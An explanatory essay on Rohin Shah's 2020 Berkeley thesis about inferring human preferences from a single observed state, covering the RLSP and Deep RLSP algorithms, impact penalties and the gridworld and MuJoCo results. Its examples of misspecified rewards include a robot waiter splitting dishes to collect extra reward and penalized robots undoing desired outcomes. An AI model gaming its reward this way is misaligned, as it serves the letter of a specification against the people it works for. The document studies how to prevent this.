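# Rohin Shah's 2020 thesis on inferring human preferences from the state of the world

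## The problem and the central idea of the thesis

Reinforcement learning trains software agents, including robots, by reward. A designer writes a reward function, which is a rule that gives each state of the world a number, and the agent learns to act so that the total over time is as large as possible. If the designer leaves something out of the rule, the agent has no reason to protect it.

Rohin Shah's doctoral thesis, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* (UC Berkeley, December 2020), is about how a robot could learn human preferences from the condition of the place where it starts work. People have usually lived or worked there for some time, arranged it to suit themselves and mostly avoided wrecking it. A robot that observes it carefully could therefore learn part of what they want before anyone tells it anything. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, both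 of Berkeley, advised the thesis. By January 2021, when Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*, Shah had joined DeepMind's technical safety team.

The abstract covers work that Shah and various colleagues also published as papers. It mentions an algorithm for small worlds, where a computer can list every state. This matches Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan presented in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). For worlds with too many states to list, the abstract describes a version with trained approximations. This matches Deep RLSP, by David Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan, which Lindner and Shah (2021) explained for a wider audience in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*. The abstract ends with the question of how a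 robot should use what it has inferred. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah, Pedro Freire, Neel Alex, Rachel Freedman, Krasheninnikov, Lawrence Chan, Michael Dennis, Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, deals with the same question. The abstract names none of the three papers, so these matches are based on subject and method.

### Why written rewards go wrong

In the running example in this work, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward function gives reward only while the robot is at the door, the robot walks through the vase. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that the robot can predict that the vase will break but has no reason to treat this as bad.

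Alice could add a penalty for broken vases, but the list of things to add is very long. Shah and Krasheninnikov illustrate this with a robot waiter. The designer gives it 1 unit of reward for each dish served and makes later rewards count for less, so that it hurries. The robot may track dirt and oil over the furniture, since cleaning up takes time and earns nothing. It may knock over a cabinet of wine bottles on its way to the table, or keep trying to serve dinner when the electricity fails. It may also split one dish into several small ones and collect the reward for each. The robot is working exactly as designed in all of these cases, so making it more reliable would not help.

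Splitting dishes differs slightly from the other failures because the designer has described the task itself badly. In the others, the task is fine, but the designer has forgotten to say what should stay as it is. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that people forget such preferences because they are used to having them satisfied and because there are so many. For example, someone asking for dinner wouldn't think to mention that the wine cabinet should stay upright. Shah and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence in which a description of an action has to specify everything the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes.

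One common proposal is an impact penalty, a deduction from reward for changing the world. It would save the vase, but it would also discourage changes that people want or do not mind. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot that goes out to buy coffee because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker. Another option is to ask people what they prefer, but this takes a lot of human effort. Lindner and Shah cite an earlier method in which a person compared 750 pairs of video clips to teach a simulated running robot, the Cheetah, to move forward. Learning a long list of unstated wishes about furniture and wine bottles would take far more questions.

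### The vase room in formal terms

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, which in this room means where everyone is standing and whether the vase is intact. An *action* is something an agent can do in a state, such as stepping to the next square. The *dynamics* are the rules that determine which state follows from a given state and action, or how likely each possible next state is. For example, in the vase room, stepping on the vase breaks it and no action mends it. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions over time.

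*Features* are measured properties of a state. The vase room has features for the number of broken vases, for standing on a carpet and for being at each door. Shah and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in the features, which means that the reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(s;\theta) = \theta^{\top} f(s)$$

Here $f(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$ and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Suppose Alice's true weights are +1 for being at the purple door and −5 for each broken vase. The *specified reward*, the one she writes down, has +1 for the door and 0 for vases. In this notation, forgetting a preference means leaving its weight at zero, though the robot can still count broken vases.

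*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward function from the behaviour of someone who is pursuing it. A robot that watched Alice take the long way round the vase every day could conclude that the weight on broken vases is negative. To draw that conclusion it needs some assumption about how well Alice chooses, since people dither and make mistakes. The usual one is that she is *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value,

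$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is, roughly, the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on from there. If two actions have equal value, she picks each half the time. When the values differ by 1 she prefers the better action by about 2.7 to 1, and when they differ by 5, by about 148 to 1. So small mistakes are common under this model and costly ones are rare.

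The formula has some justification beyond convenience. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it as the most random way for a person to choose while still coming within a fixed margin of the best reward on average. But it describes someone who already knows how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) calls the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation, because people are often still learning how to act well in their surroundings. The paper proves that some algorithms can recover a learner's reward under certain conditions and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings. The same worry applies to the thesis. If Alice broke a vase in her first week because she had not yet learned where it stood, a robot that assumes she is competent will infer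 from the pieces that she did not much mind breaking it.

### One state as evidence

The thesis takes away nearly all of the evidence that inverse reinforcement learning normally relies on. In the abstract Shah calls the human H and the robot R; the human in the papers is Alice. She starts in a past state $s_{-T}$ and acts for $T$ steps, a number called the horizon, which produces the trajectory

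$$s_{-T},\ a_{-T},\ \ldots,\ s_{-1},\ a_{-1},\ s_0$$

The robot switches on after Alice has acted. It sees only the observed state $s_0$, not Alice's actions or the earlier states. It has to infer her reward weights $\theta$ from $s_0$, the dynamics and the features. Shah and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning from a single state.

The thesis and the 2019 paper claim, in almost the same words, that the state of an environment where humans have been acting "is already optimized for what humans want". A single snapshot of it could therefore hold much information about their wishes. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated this by imagining an AI system that understands physics but has never encountered people. It arrives on Earth and finds box-shaped structures with panes of glass at regular intervals, lit from inside at night. It also finds liquids in glasses that would be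 very easy to tip over but mostly haven't been. A random arrangement of atoms would look nothing like this. If someone then tells the system that the order comes from somebody pursuing goals, it can begin to work out what the goals were.

Jeon and colleagues use a more everyday example, a row of shoes lined up at the entrance of a house, which they fit into a general account of how people reveal what they want. In this account, almost any human behaviour is a choice from a set of options, and the robot learns by comparing the chosen option with the rejected ones. When a person compares two video clips, the robot can see both options, but when it observes a room, the options are all the states the occupants could have left it in. The robot has to work out that set itself, and Jeon and colleagues warn that getting an unobserved set of options wrong can spoil the inference.

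### What effort reveals

Lindner and Shah ask the reader to imagine walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Visitors become careful at once. Most of them have never been in that situation, so experience does not explain it, and evolution can hardly have prepared anyone for card houses. They are careful because a house of cards does not build itself. Somebody spent a lot of effort on it, and would not have done so without caring about the result. (A visitor with a destructive streak may want to knock it down, Lindner and Shah add in a footnote, but even that visitor knows it would count as destruction.)

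In general, anything that took effort to bring about or preserve is evidence of a preference, while anything that would have happened anyway is not. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain why with a procedure that would be far too slow in practice. It takes every possible reward function, simulates what Alice would have done for $T$ steps if she had it, and keeps the reward functions whose outcomes are compatible with the observed state. RLSP is a way to get the same information with a feasible amount of computation.

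If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it. If she had not cared, she would probably have knocked it over at some point while crossing the room. An intact vase therefore suggests that she wanted it whole. This inference depends mostly on the second step, which gets stronger the more often she crosses the room, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an indifferent Alice has a 10% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing, and an Alice who cares about it never breaks it. After one crossing, an intact vase is only about 1.1 times as likely if she cares as if she is indifferent, so the robot has learned almost nothing. After 50 crossings, an indifferent Alice would have had only about a 0.5% chance of leaving the vase whole, so an intact vase is almost 200 times as likely if she cares.

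If the vase is covered in dust, the robot has no reason to infer that Alice values dust. Dust settles whether or not anyone wants it to, so an Alice who likes dusty vases and an Alice who never thinks about dust would both leave the vase in this condition. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses stays near 1 however long she has lived there. The dust is weak evidence that Alice doesn't hate it, since she would have wiped it off if she did. A full basket of apples beside an apple tree is more informative. Apples don't get into baskets on their own, so almost every reward function that ignores apples would have left the basket empty, and a full one suggests that Alice wants apples picked. From this the robot could infer a task to take over, whereas the intact vase only showed it something to avoid.

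The intact vase is evidence of Alice's preferences only if she would have behaved differently with different preferences and the difference would have left a trace. "Effort" is a slightly loose word for this, because a vase in a locked room stays intact without any effort. In Lindner and Shah's carpet example, the room looks the same whether or not Alice likes walking on carpets, so the robot should draw no conclusion about them.

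One obvious objection is that the world is full of things nobody wants. Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan, who hosts TalkRL, asked Shah whether a robot would conclude from hunger and traffic accidents that people want these to continue. Shah replied that a robot able to see the whole world would also see the trucks and cargo ships people have built to move food, and would conclude that people care about having food, though not to the exclusion of everything else. It might also conclude that Western countries care a lot about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. Shah granted that this is perhaps not the lesson one would want a robot to learn, but thought it was accurate, judging by what those countries do. His reply seems right, but it shows a real limit of the effort argument, which recovers the preferences people have acted on, even where these fall short of their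 own ideals.

### Why forgotten preferences show up, and why the robot must know the dynamics

People don't think to tell a robot to keep the vase intact, because it already is and they are used to that. But since they could easily have broken it, the intact vase is evidence that they want it kept that way. Shah's main theoretical point in the abstract is that a single observed state is especially good evidence of what a robot should not change, which is also what people tend to forget to mention. The state is less informative about chores. An unwashed floor is poor evidence that anyone wants it washed, but a person who wants a clean floor will generally ask for one. Instructions and the state of the room therefore complement each other, although a robot that relied on the room alone would be inclined to leave everything as it is.

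The same reasoning explains the common intuition that a robot should do nothing when in doubt. Shah and Krasheninnikov observe that once people have arranged a place to their liking, most ways of changing it make it worse.

All of this depends on the robot knowing the dynamics. An intact vase is informative because vases break easily and do not mend. If broken vases reassembled themselves overnight, the robot would learn nothing from finding one whole in the morning. A robot that could tell dusty vases from clean ones, but did not know that dust settles by itself, could only explain the dust by supposing that Alice put it there on purpose. Shah and colleagues write that without knowing the dynamics, it is hard to tell whether people created some feature of the state at all.

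The robot also cannot learn the dynamics from the observed state, because a single snapshot does not show how one state leads to another. Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows both the dynamics and a hand-written list of features, and they call both assumptions unrealistic. On TalkRL, Shah suggested that a system could learn the dynamics from other data. This is plausible because how vases break does not depend on Alice, so a robot can learn it in places she has never been.

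## Inferring a reward from one state in a small world

RLSP takes the dynamics and the features as given and searches for the reward weights $\theta$ that make the observed state most probable. For each candidate set of weights, it predicts how Alice would have behaved and calculates how often that behaviour would have left the room as the robot finds it. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

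### Predicting what Alice would have done

Shah and colleagues took their model of Alice from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method for learning rewards from demonstrations. She is Boltzmann-rational, and a procedure called soft value iteration supplies the values $Q$ behind her choices. It starts at the last time step and works backwards:

$$Q_t(s,a)=\theta^{\top}f(s)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),\qquad V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

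Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $V_t(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ at time $t$. Everything after the last step is worth zero. Ordinary value iteration would set $V_t(s)$ to the $Q$ of the best action. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the logarithm of summed exponentials as a "soft" maximum. This maximum is close to the largest $Q$ when one action is far better than the others, and somewhat above it when several are about equally good.

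The softness matters because a model of a perfectly rational Alice gives any mistake zero probability, so a single mistake would rule out her true reward. The soft model gives every action some probability, so a mistake only makes the true reward look less likely.

To get the probability of one complete past, RLSP multiplies the probabilities of its starting state, of each action and of each transition. The robot has seen only the end of the story, so RLSP adds up every past that ends in $s_0$:

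$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{s_{-T},a_{-T},\ldots,s_{-1},a_{-1}}p(s_{-T})\prod_{t=-T}^{-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

A constructed example, small enough to work by hand, shows how the inference behaves. A vase starts intact. At each step Alice either keeps it or breaks it, and breaking is permanent. She gets a reward of $\theta$ for each step with the vase broken and zero for each step with it intact. Both actions are still available after the vase breaks, but they then have the same effect.

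With a horizon of one step, the chance of finding the vase intact is

$$p(\text{intact}\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

This is 0.50 if Alice is indifferent ($\theta=0$) and 0.88 if she dislikes broken vases ($\theta=-2$). With two steps, the chances are 0.25 and 0.85. Compared with indifference, disliking broken vases therefore makes an intact vase about 1.8 times as likely after one step and 3.4 times as likely after two. If Alice dislikes broken vases, she is also more careful on the first of two steps, keeping the vase intact 97% of the time compared with 88% on the last, because an early breakage would bother her for longer.

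What the robot infers about Alice's tastes can change with the actions it lists as available, including the two in the broken state. If a broken vase left Alice with only one action, an indifferent Alice would keep the vase two times in three, because the soft maximum gives a higher value to states with more options.

If nothing Alice did could have broken the vase, the probability of finding it intact is 1 for every $\theta$, so the robot learns nothing about $\theta$ from seeing it intact.

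### Finding the weights

RLSP improves its estimate by gradient ascent. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises $\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)$ fastest, and the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step that way. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient is a weighted sum over possible pasts:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p(\tau\mid s_0,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\ln p(\tau\mid\theta)$$

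Each possible past $\tau$ contributes the gradient that inverse reinforcement learning would use if the robot had watched $\tau$. This gradient is weighted by the probability of $\tau$ given the observed state and the current estimate of $\theta$.

The gradient for one past is itself a sum, with one term per step:

$$g_t(s,a)=f(s)-F_t(s)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[F_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $F_t(s)$ is the total of each feature that Alice could expect from state $s$ until the robot arrives, if the current weights were right. The term compares the expected totals before and after she chooses $a$. If her choice lowers the expected number of broken vases, the weight on broken vases goes down. Because the comparison uses expectations, the algorithm does not treat bad luck as her choice. Shah and colleagues derived this exact form because the earlier approximation needed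 enough demonstrations for luck to average out.

For the intact vase and a one-step horizon, only one past is possible. Alice kept the vase, so she could expect no broken vases after her choice, against $e^{\theta}/(1+e^{\theta})$ before it. The gradient is

$$-\frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}}$$

Suppose instead that the robot finds the vase broken after two steps, and that its current estimate is $\theta=0$. Given the broken vase, the probability is 2/3 that Alice broke it at once and 1/3 that she waited until the second step. The first past contains two steps with a broken vase and the second contains one, while the expected number under the current estimate is 1.25. The gradients are therefore +0.75 and −0.25, and weighting them by the probabilities of the two pasts gives a sum of about +0.42. The estimate moves towards Alice liking broken vases, but the possibility that she broke it late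 makes the move smaller, because someone who wanted a broken vase could have had one sooner.

Listing every past is hopeless for longer horizons. With five actions and 20 steps, Alice has about 95 trillion possible sequences of actions. RLSP avoids the list by dynamic programming, which reuses the answers to smaller problems. Two pasts that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so the algorithm can merge them. For each state and time it keeps only the probability $p_t(s)$ of being there and a running total $G_t(s)$ of the gradients of all the ways of getting there, weighted by their probabilities. A backward pass computes Alice's policy and the expected features. A forward pass then updates the two stored quantities. If $w_t(s,a,s')$ is the probability that Alice, being in state $s$, chooses action $a$ and ends up in $s'$, the updates are

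$$p_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}w_t(s,a,s')\,p_t(s)$$

$$G_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}w_t(s,a,s')\,\bigl(G_t(s)+p_t(s)\,g_t(s,a)\bigr)$$

Dividing $G_0(s_0)$ by $p_0(s_0)$ gives the exact gradient. The computation now grows linearly with the horizon, but the algorithm still needs an entry for every state, so RLSP is limited to small worlds.

### Why the algorithm needs a prior

In the one-step example, the gradient is negative for every value of $\theta$ because making Alice hate broken vases more always makes the intact vase slightly more probable. Gradient ascent therefore lowers $\theta$ without limit, even though one intact vase is little evidence of such an extreme preference.

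Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over the weights that makes very large values improbable before the robot has seen anything. RLSP adds the gradient of the log prior to the gradient from the evidence. For a standard normal prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the added term is $-\theta$, which pulls the estimate back towards zero more strongly the further away it is. The two gradients cancel at about $\theta=-0.40$ for a one-step horizon and $-0.73$ for two steps. If Alice could not have broken the vase, the estimate stays at 0.

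The size of the inferred reward depends heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the one-step estimate becomes −1.56 on the same evidence. The sign is more reliable, but the robot also needs the size to weigh the inferred reward against another one.

RLSP returns only the most probable set of weights. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples from the whole range of plausible weights, but it was slower and noisier in early experiments, and they did not test it further. They thought the full range could still be useful because the robot could use it to see which features it was unsure about and should ask Alice about.

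### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. For each one they fixed a true reward, a specified reward that usually left out part of the true one, Alice's past state and the observed state. The robot then acted on the sum

$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ is the inferred reward, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the specified reward and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The inferred reward alone would make a dull test, because it usually rates the observed state highest and the robot could satisfy it by standing still. The score was the true reward that the robot could expect to collect, as a fraction of the best possible.

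The experimenters tuned the trade-off parameter for every method. This makes the comparison fair, but a robot in a real house has no true reward to tune against. Lindner and Shah later wrote that there is no clear way to set the balance, because it depends on the scales of the two rewards. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the Gaussian prior on the specified reward, so that RLSP would return a combined reward directly. This performed about as well as adding the two rewards, though adding was perhaps slightly more robust.

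One rival followed the specified reward alone. Another added a deviation penalty, which grows with the distance between the current features and those of the observed state. The most serious competitor was relative reachability, an impact penalty from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It charges the robot for closing off states that it could otherwise have reached:

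$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

$R(x;s)$ measures how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $s$, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $s'_t$ is a baseline, which in these tests was the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. $R$ did not depend on how long the robot took to get from one state to another, so the robot was penalized only for irreversible changes. This version was a strong competitor because it was among the best across Krakovna and colleagues' own experiments.

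| Test | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP, past state known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase room | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
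| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the vase room, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot walked around the vase. RLSP also wrongly inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because Alice's likely routes to her door happened to cross them.

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The deviation penalty covers everything, including the train's position, so under it the robot broke the train immediately to stop it moving. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants.

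The apple test has three trees and a basket, which was empty in the past state and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The specified reward is zero everywhere. RLSP inferred that apples in the basket were good and apples on trees were bad, and the robot continued the harvest. No penalty could have passed this test, because a penalty can only discourage actions. The suite was built to display what RLSP can do, which matters when interpreting the other methods' failures on the apple test.

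In the battery test, the train stops after ten steps unless it gets a fresh battery. Alice started with two batteries and one is left. The specified reward includes the running train in the easy version, but only the purple door in the hard version. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train running, but also that she disliked batteries, since the two preferences would have left almost the same evidence. The mistake did no harm here because the only thing to do with a battery was to put it in the train, but it might have mattered if batteries could also be thrown in a bin.

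The far-away vase stands on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that Alice could have broken it only by taking a very long path, and such paths add little to the likelihood. RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. Both penalties protected the vase because they don't depend on what Alice did. Lindner and Shah later found that Deep RLSP behaved the same way as RLSP in all these rooms.

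### What impact penalties get right and wrong

Penalties still have an advantage after these tests, because they protect things nobody has had occasion to protect before. But they also have problems, and how they behave depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues designed a test in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, a robot under the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt to prevent the irreversible change of the customer eating it. In another test, the robot earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. When the baseline was a world where the robot had done nothing, some versions of the penalty led it to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed in that world.

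Krakovna and colleagues fixed both problems with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* still used this baseline in 2025.

The 2025 paper's reasons are that the baseline never penalizes an agent twice for the same effect and never penalizes inaction. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection to attainable utility preservation, a related method that penalizes changes in how well an agent could pursue other rewards. The objection is that this method protects the agent's own options, which may not be the ones that matter to the people nearby.

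Krakovna and colleagues also criticised RLSP for using the starting state as its baseline. They expected this to make a robot interfere with changes it had not caused, as the robot in the sushi restaurant did. RLSP let the toy train keep moving, which is evidence against this, but one train is a limited test. The inferred reward depends only on the state of the room, so a robot that has learned a penalty for broken vases has as much reason to stop Alice from breaking one as to avoid breaking one itself.

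### Getting the past wrong

For the results in the table, the robot knows exactly where Alice began. A robot usually wouldn't know this, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior over the past state, which treats every starting state as equally likely. This barely changes the algorithm. The forward pass starts from a distribution over states instead of a single state.

Most of the inferred weights became weaker, because Alice might have started somewhere that gave her no chance to break the vase, or with an apple or two already in the basket, in which case she had picked fewer and presumably cared less about them. The robot still behaved well in every room. The spurious preference for carpets disappeared, since many of the additional routes did not cross any.

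When the robot did not know the past state, it learned to avoid breaking even the far-away vase. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest path to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she had avoided it. Shah and colleagues argue that this reduces overfitting, because the robot no longer relies on the few pasts that fit one known start. That seems right for this room, but the robot's inference depends on journeys that Alice never made, and it was correct because she did care about the vase.

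The robot needs to know the horizon $T$ more precisely. If it assumes that Alice acted for only a step or two, almost any goal could explain what she did, and it learns little. If it assumes too long a horizon, it still learns well what to leave alone, because the vase appears to have survived more chances to break, but it learns tasks less well. Two apples collected in 100 steps suggest that Alice has little interest in apples. In the battery room, Alice must have waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which would make sense under hardly any reward function.

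When the horizon was wrong, performance fell towards that of the specified reward alone, and Shah and colleagues conclude that RLSP does no harm in such cases. They add that this may be true only in their gridworlds. People make long plans, and a robot that sees only part of one could infer a bad reward. The equations make this worse by treating the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plans, so a kitchen full of half-chopped vegetables would look like something she wanted for its own sake.

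### What the method takes for granted

RLSP needs hand-made features as well as the true dynamics. In the vase room, the robot has only a few weights to set, and one of them is for broken vases. Whoever chose the features had already decided that broken vases were worth counting, which is a good part of what the robot was supposed to find out. Without such a list, the reward has too few constraints. Lindner and Shah warn that a reward free to take any form could give 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other. Krakovna and colleagues count the reliance on features, which relative reachability doesn't need, as a reason the method is not yet general.

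RLSP also assumes that when the world is the way people want it, their actions made it that way. Shah and colleagues give the oxygen in the atmosphere as a counterexample. Everyone wants the oxygen, but it is there in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that people want it. The researchers think this matters little for household robots, which are unlikely to alter the atmosphere, but could be important for more capable systems.

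## Extending the method to worlds too large to list

RLSP keeps a table with a probability and a running total for every state of the world. That works for a room of a few dozen squares, but larger worlds have too many states to list. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of the building game Minecraft, where a world 1,000 blocks long, wide and high, with 440 kinds of block, has $440^{10^9}$ possible states. A simulated robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many. Deep RLSP replaces the table with function approximators, which are trained models, such as neural networks, that estimate a quantity instead of looking it up.

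### Sampling the past backwards

If the robot cannot add up every past, it could sample some of them. The simplest way is to put a simulated Alice somewhere, let her act for $T$ steps and keep the run if it ends in the observed state $s_0$. Nearly all runs end somewhere else. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* that earlier researchers who sampled forwards needed more than 300,000 simulated paths for each possible goal, in a room of only 7 by 7 squares. In a world with continuous positions, a forward run would practically never end exactly in $s_0$.

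Deep RLSP starts at $s_0$ and works backwards, so every sampled past ends at $s_0$. Chandra and colleagues, whose algorithm also works backwards, compare this to computer graphics, where software traces rays from the camera back to a lamp because most light leaving a lamp never enters the camera.

Going backwards takes two learned models. An *inverse policy* predicts which action Alice has just taken, given the state she ended up in. An *inverse dynamics model* then predicts the state in which she took it:

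$$a_t\sim\pi^{-1}(a_t\mid s_{t+1}),\qquad s_t\sim\mathcal{T}^{-1}(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

Alternating between the inverse policy and the inverse dynamics model gives a trajectory that reaches as far back as the user likes. The inverse dynamics model learns from recorded transitions, which Lindner and Shah mostly collected from a simulated robot moving at random, so they needed no demonstrations. The inverse policy learns from the behaviour of a forward policy, the algorithm's current estimate of how Alice acts. When the reward estimate changes, the forward policy changes too, and the inverse policy must be updated to match.

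Physics alone does not determine the inverse dynamics. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)\propto P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,P(s_t\mid a_t)$$

and the last factor depends on where Alice tends to be when she takes that action. A model trained on random movement learns this factor from an agent that wanders about, which may be a poor guide to someone with a purpose. Chandra and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method over Deep RLSP that it handles prior beliefs about the starting state in a principled way. The criticism seems fair, since in the small rooms a change of belief about where Alice began was enough to alter what RLSP inferred about the far-away vase.

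### The gradient in three steps

Deep RLSP still adjusts reward weights $\theta$ by gradient ascent on the probability of the observed state. It estimates the gradient by simulating backwards from $s_0$ for $T$ steps, simulating forwards from the state where that ends, and subtracting one set of feature totals from the other:

$$\nabla_\theta\ln p(s_0\mid\theta)\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Bigl[\sum_t\phi(s_t)\Bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Bigl[\sum_t\phi(s_t)\Bigr]$$

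Here $\phi(s)$ is the list of learned features of state $s$. The backward run estimates what Alice did, and the forward run simulates what she would have done from the same start if the current weights were right. The update raises the weights on features that are more common in the backward run than in the forward run. When the two match, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

In the constructed vase example, there are two steps, the current estimate is $\theta=0$, and we assume the inverse models are accurate. No action mends a vase, so any past that ends with an intact vase had an intact vase throughout, and the backward total for broken vases is 0. The forward simulation starts with the same intact vase, but the simulated Alice is indifferent to it, and the vase is broken for 1.25 steps on average. The gradient is −1.25, so the weight on broken vases falls. Once the weight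 reaches −2, the simulated Alice is careful enough that the forward total is only about 0.18, and the gradient shrinks to about −0.18. Dust settles in both simulations, so its contributions cancel and its weight doesn't change.

The exact gradient reduces to the simple difference of totals only if every action has a certain outcome. Otherwise, the expectations it compares at each step do not cancel. Suppose a cat occasionally breaks the vase, Alice cannot, and the robot finds it broken. The backward run then contains a broken vase and most forward runs do not, so the estimate moves towards Alice liking broken vases. The exact gradient would be zero, because nothing she did affected the outcome.

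### Learning features, and lengthening the horizon

The gridworld experiments used hand-written features. Deep RLSP learns its features in a separate step, before it uses $s_0$. Otherwise it could learn a feature found only in $s_0$ and put all the reward's weight on it, which would just mark the observed state as good. A single example cannot rule out this reward, because if Alice had it, she would have headed straight for $s_0$.

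Lindner and Shah used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the state from that list. These numbers serve as the features, so the designer doesn't have to choose features by hand, but the method then depends on the recorded data. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the states it has seen. If an agent wandering around a house never reached the room with the vase, the list might contain no number for broken vases, and then no choice of weights could protect them.

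The horizon grows during training from 1 step to 10. The forward policy is poor at first, so the predictions of an inverse policy trained on it would be unreliable by the tenth step back. Predicting one step back is easier, and the reward learned from it improves the forward policy for the next, longer horizon.

### Simulated robots

Lindner, Shah, Abbeel and Dragan tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used to train simulated robots to walk. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to make two simple bodies move, the two-legged Cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. For each task, they trained a policy on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. Deep RLSP had to infer the task from those states alone. They ran each test with three random seeds, which is few for a method with this many trained parts.

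Deep RLSP got both the Cheetah and the Hopper to move forward, though less well than policies trained directly on the true reward. The pendulum result needs more caution because its models were trained partly on runs in which an expert policy held the pendulum upright, and the main attraction of the method is that it needs no such examples.

The researchers also ran GAIL, an imitation-learning method, but they gave it actions as well as states, and a robot arriving in Alice's room would not know her actions. AverageFeatures is a better test of the idea. It ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed state. When the task was to make the Cheetah run backwards, AverageFeatures scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730, given one observed state.

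On this task, simulating the past more than halved the score. This is probably because a state in MuJoCo includes velocities as well as joint positions, as Lindner and Shah mention. A snapshot of a Cheetah running backwards therefore contains its backward speed, so a robot that copies the snapshot has to run backwards, which earns the true reward.

Lindner and Shah also tested the more interesting case of behaviour for which nobody has a reward function. They used DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied skills without being told what to look for, and picked out two Cheetah skills, balancing on the front leg and jumping. Deep RLSP again had to reproduce each behaviour from one state or a few. Since there was no true reward to score against, the researchers judged the results by watching videos. The imitation of the balancing Cheetah roughly reproduced the behaviour, though it did not balance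 especially well and sometimes touched the ground with its head. This is encouraging, but judging by eye gives little evidence of how close the inferred reward is to any particular one.

### What simulating the past adds

Inferring the past is useful when the observed state contains things that Alice did not bring about. A snapshot of the vase room includes the dust and the toy train's position as well as the intact vase, and a method that copies the snapshot has no basis for treating them differently. For the running Cheetah, by contrast, almost everything visible in the state is part of the behaviour the robot should learn.

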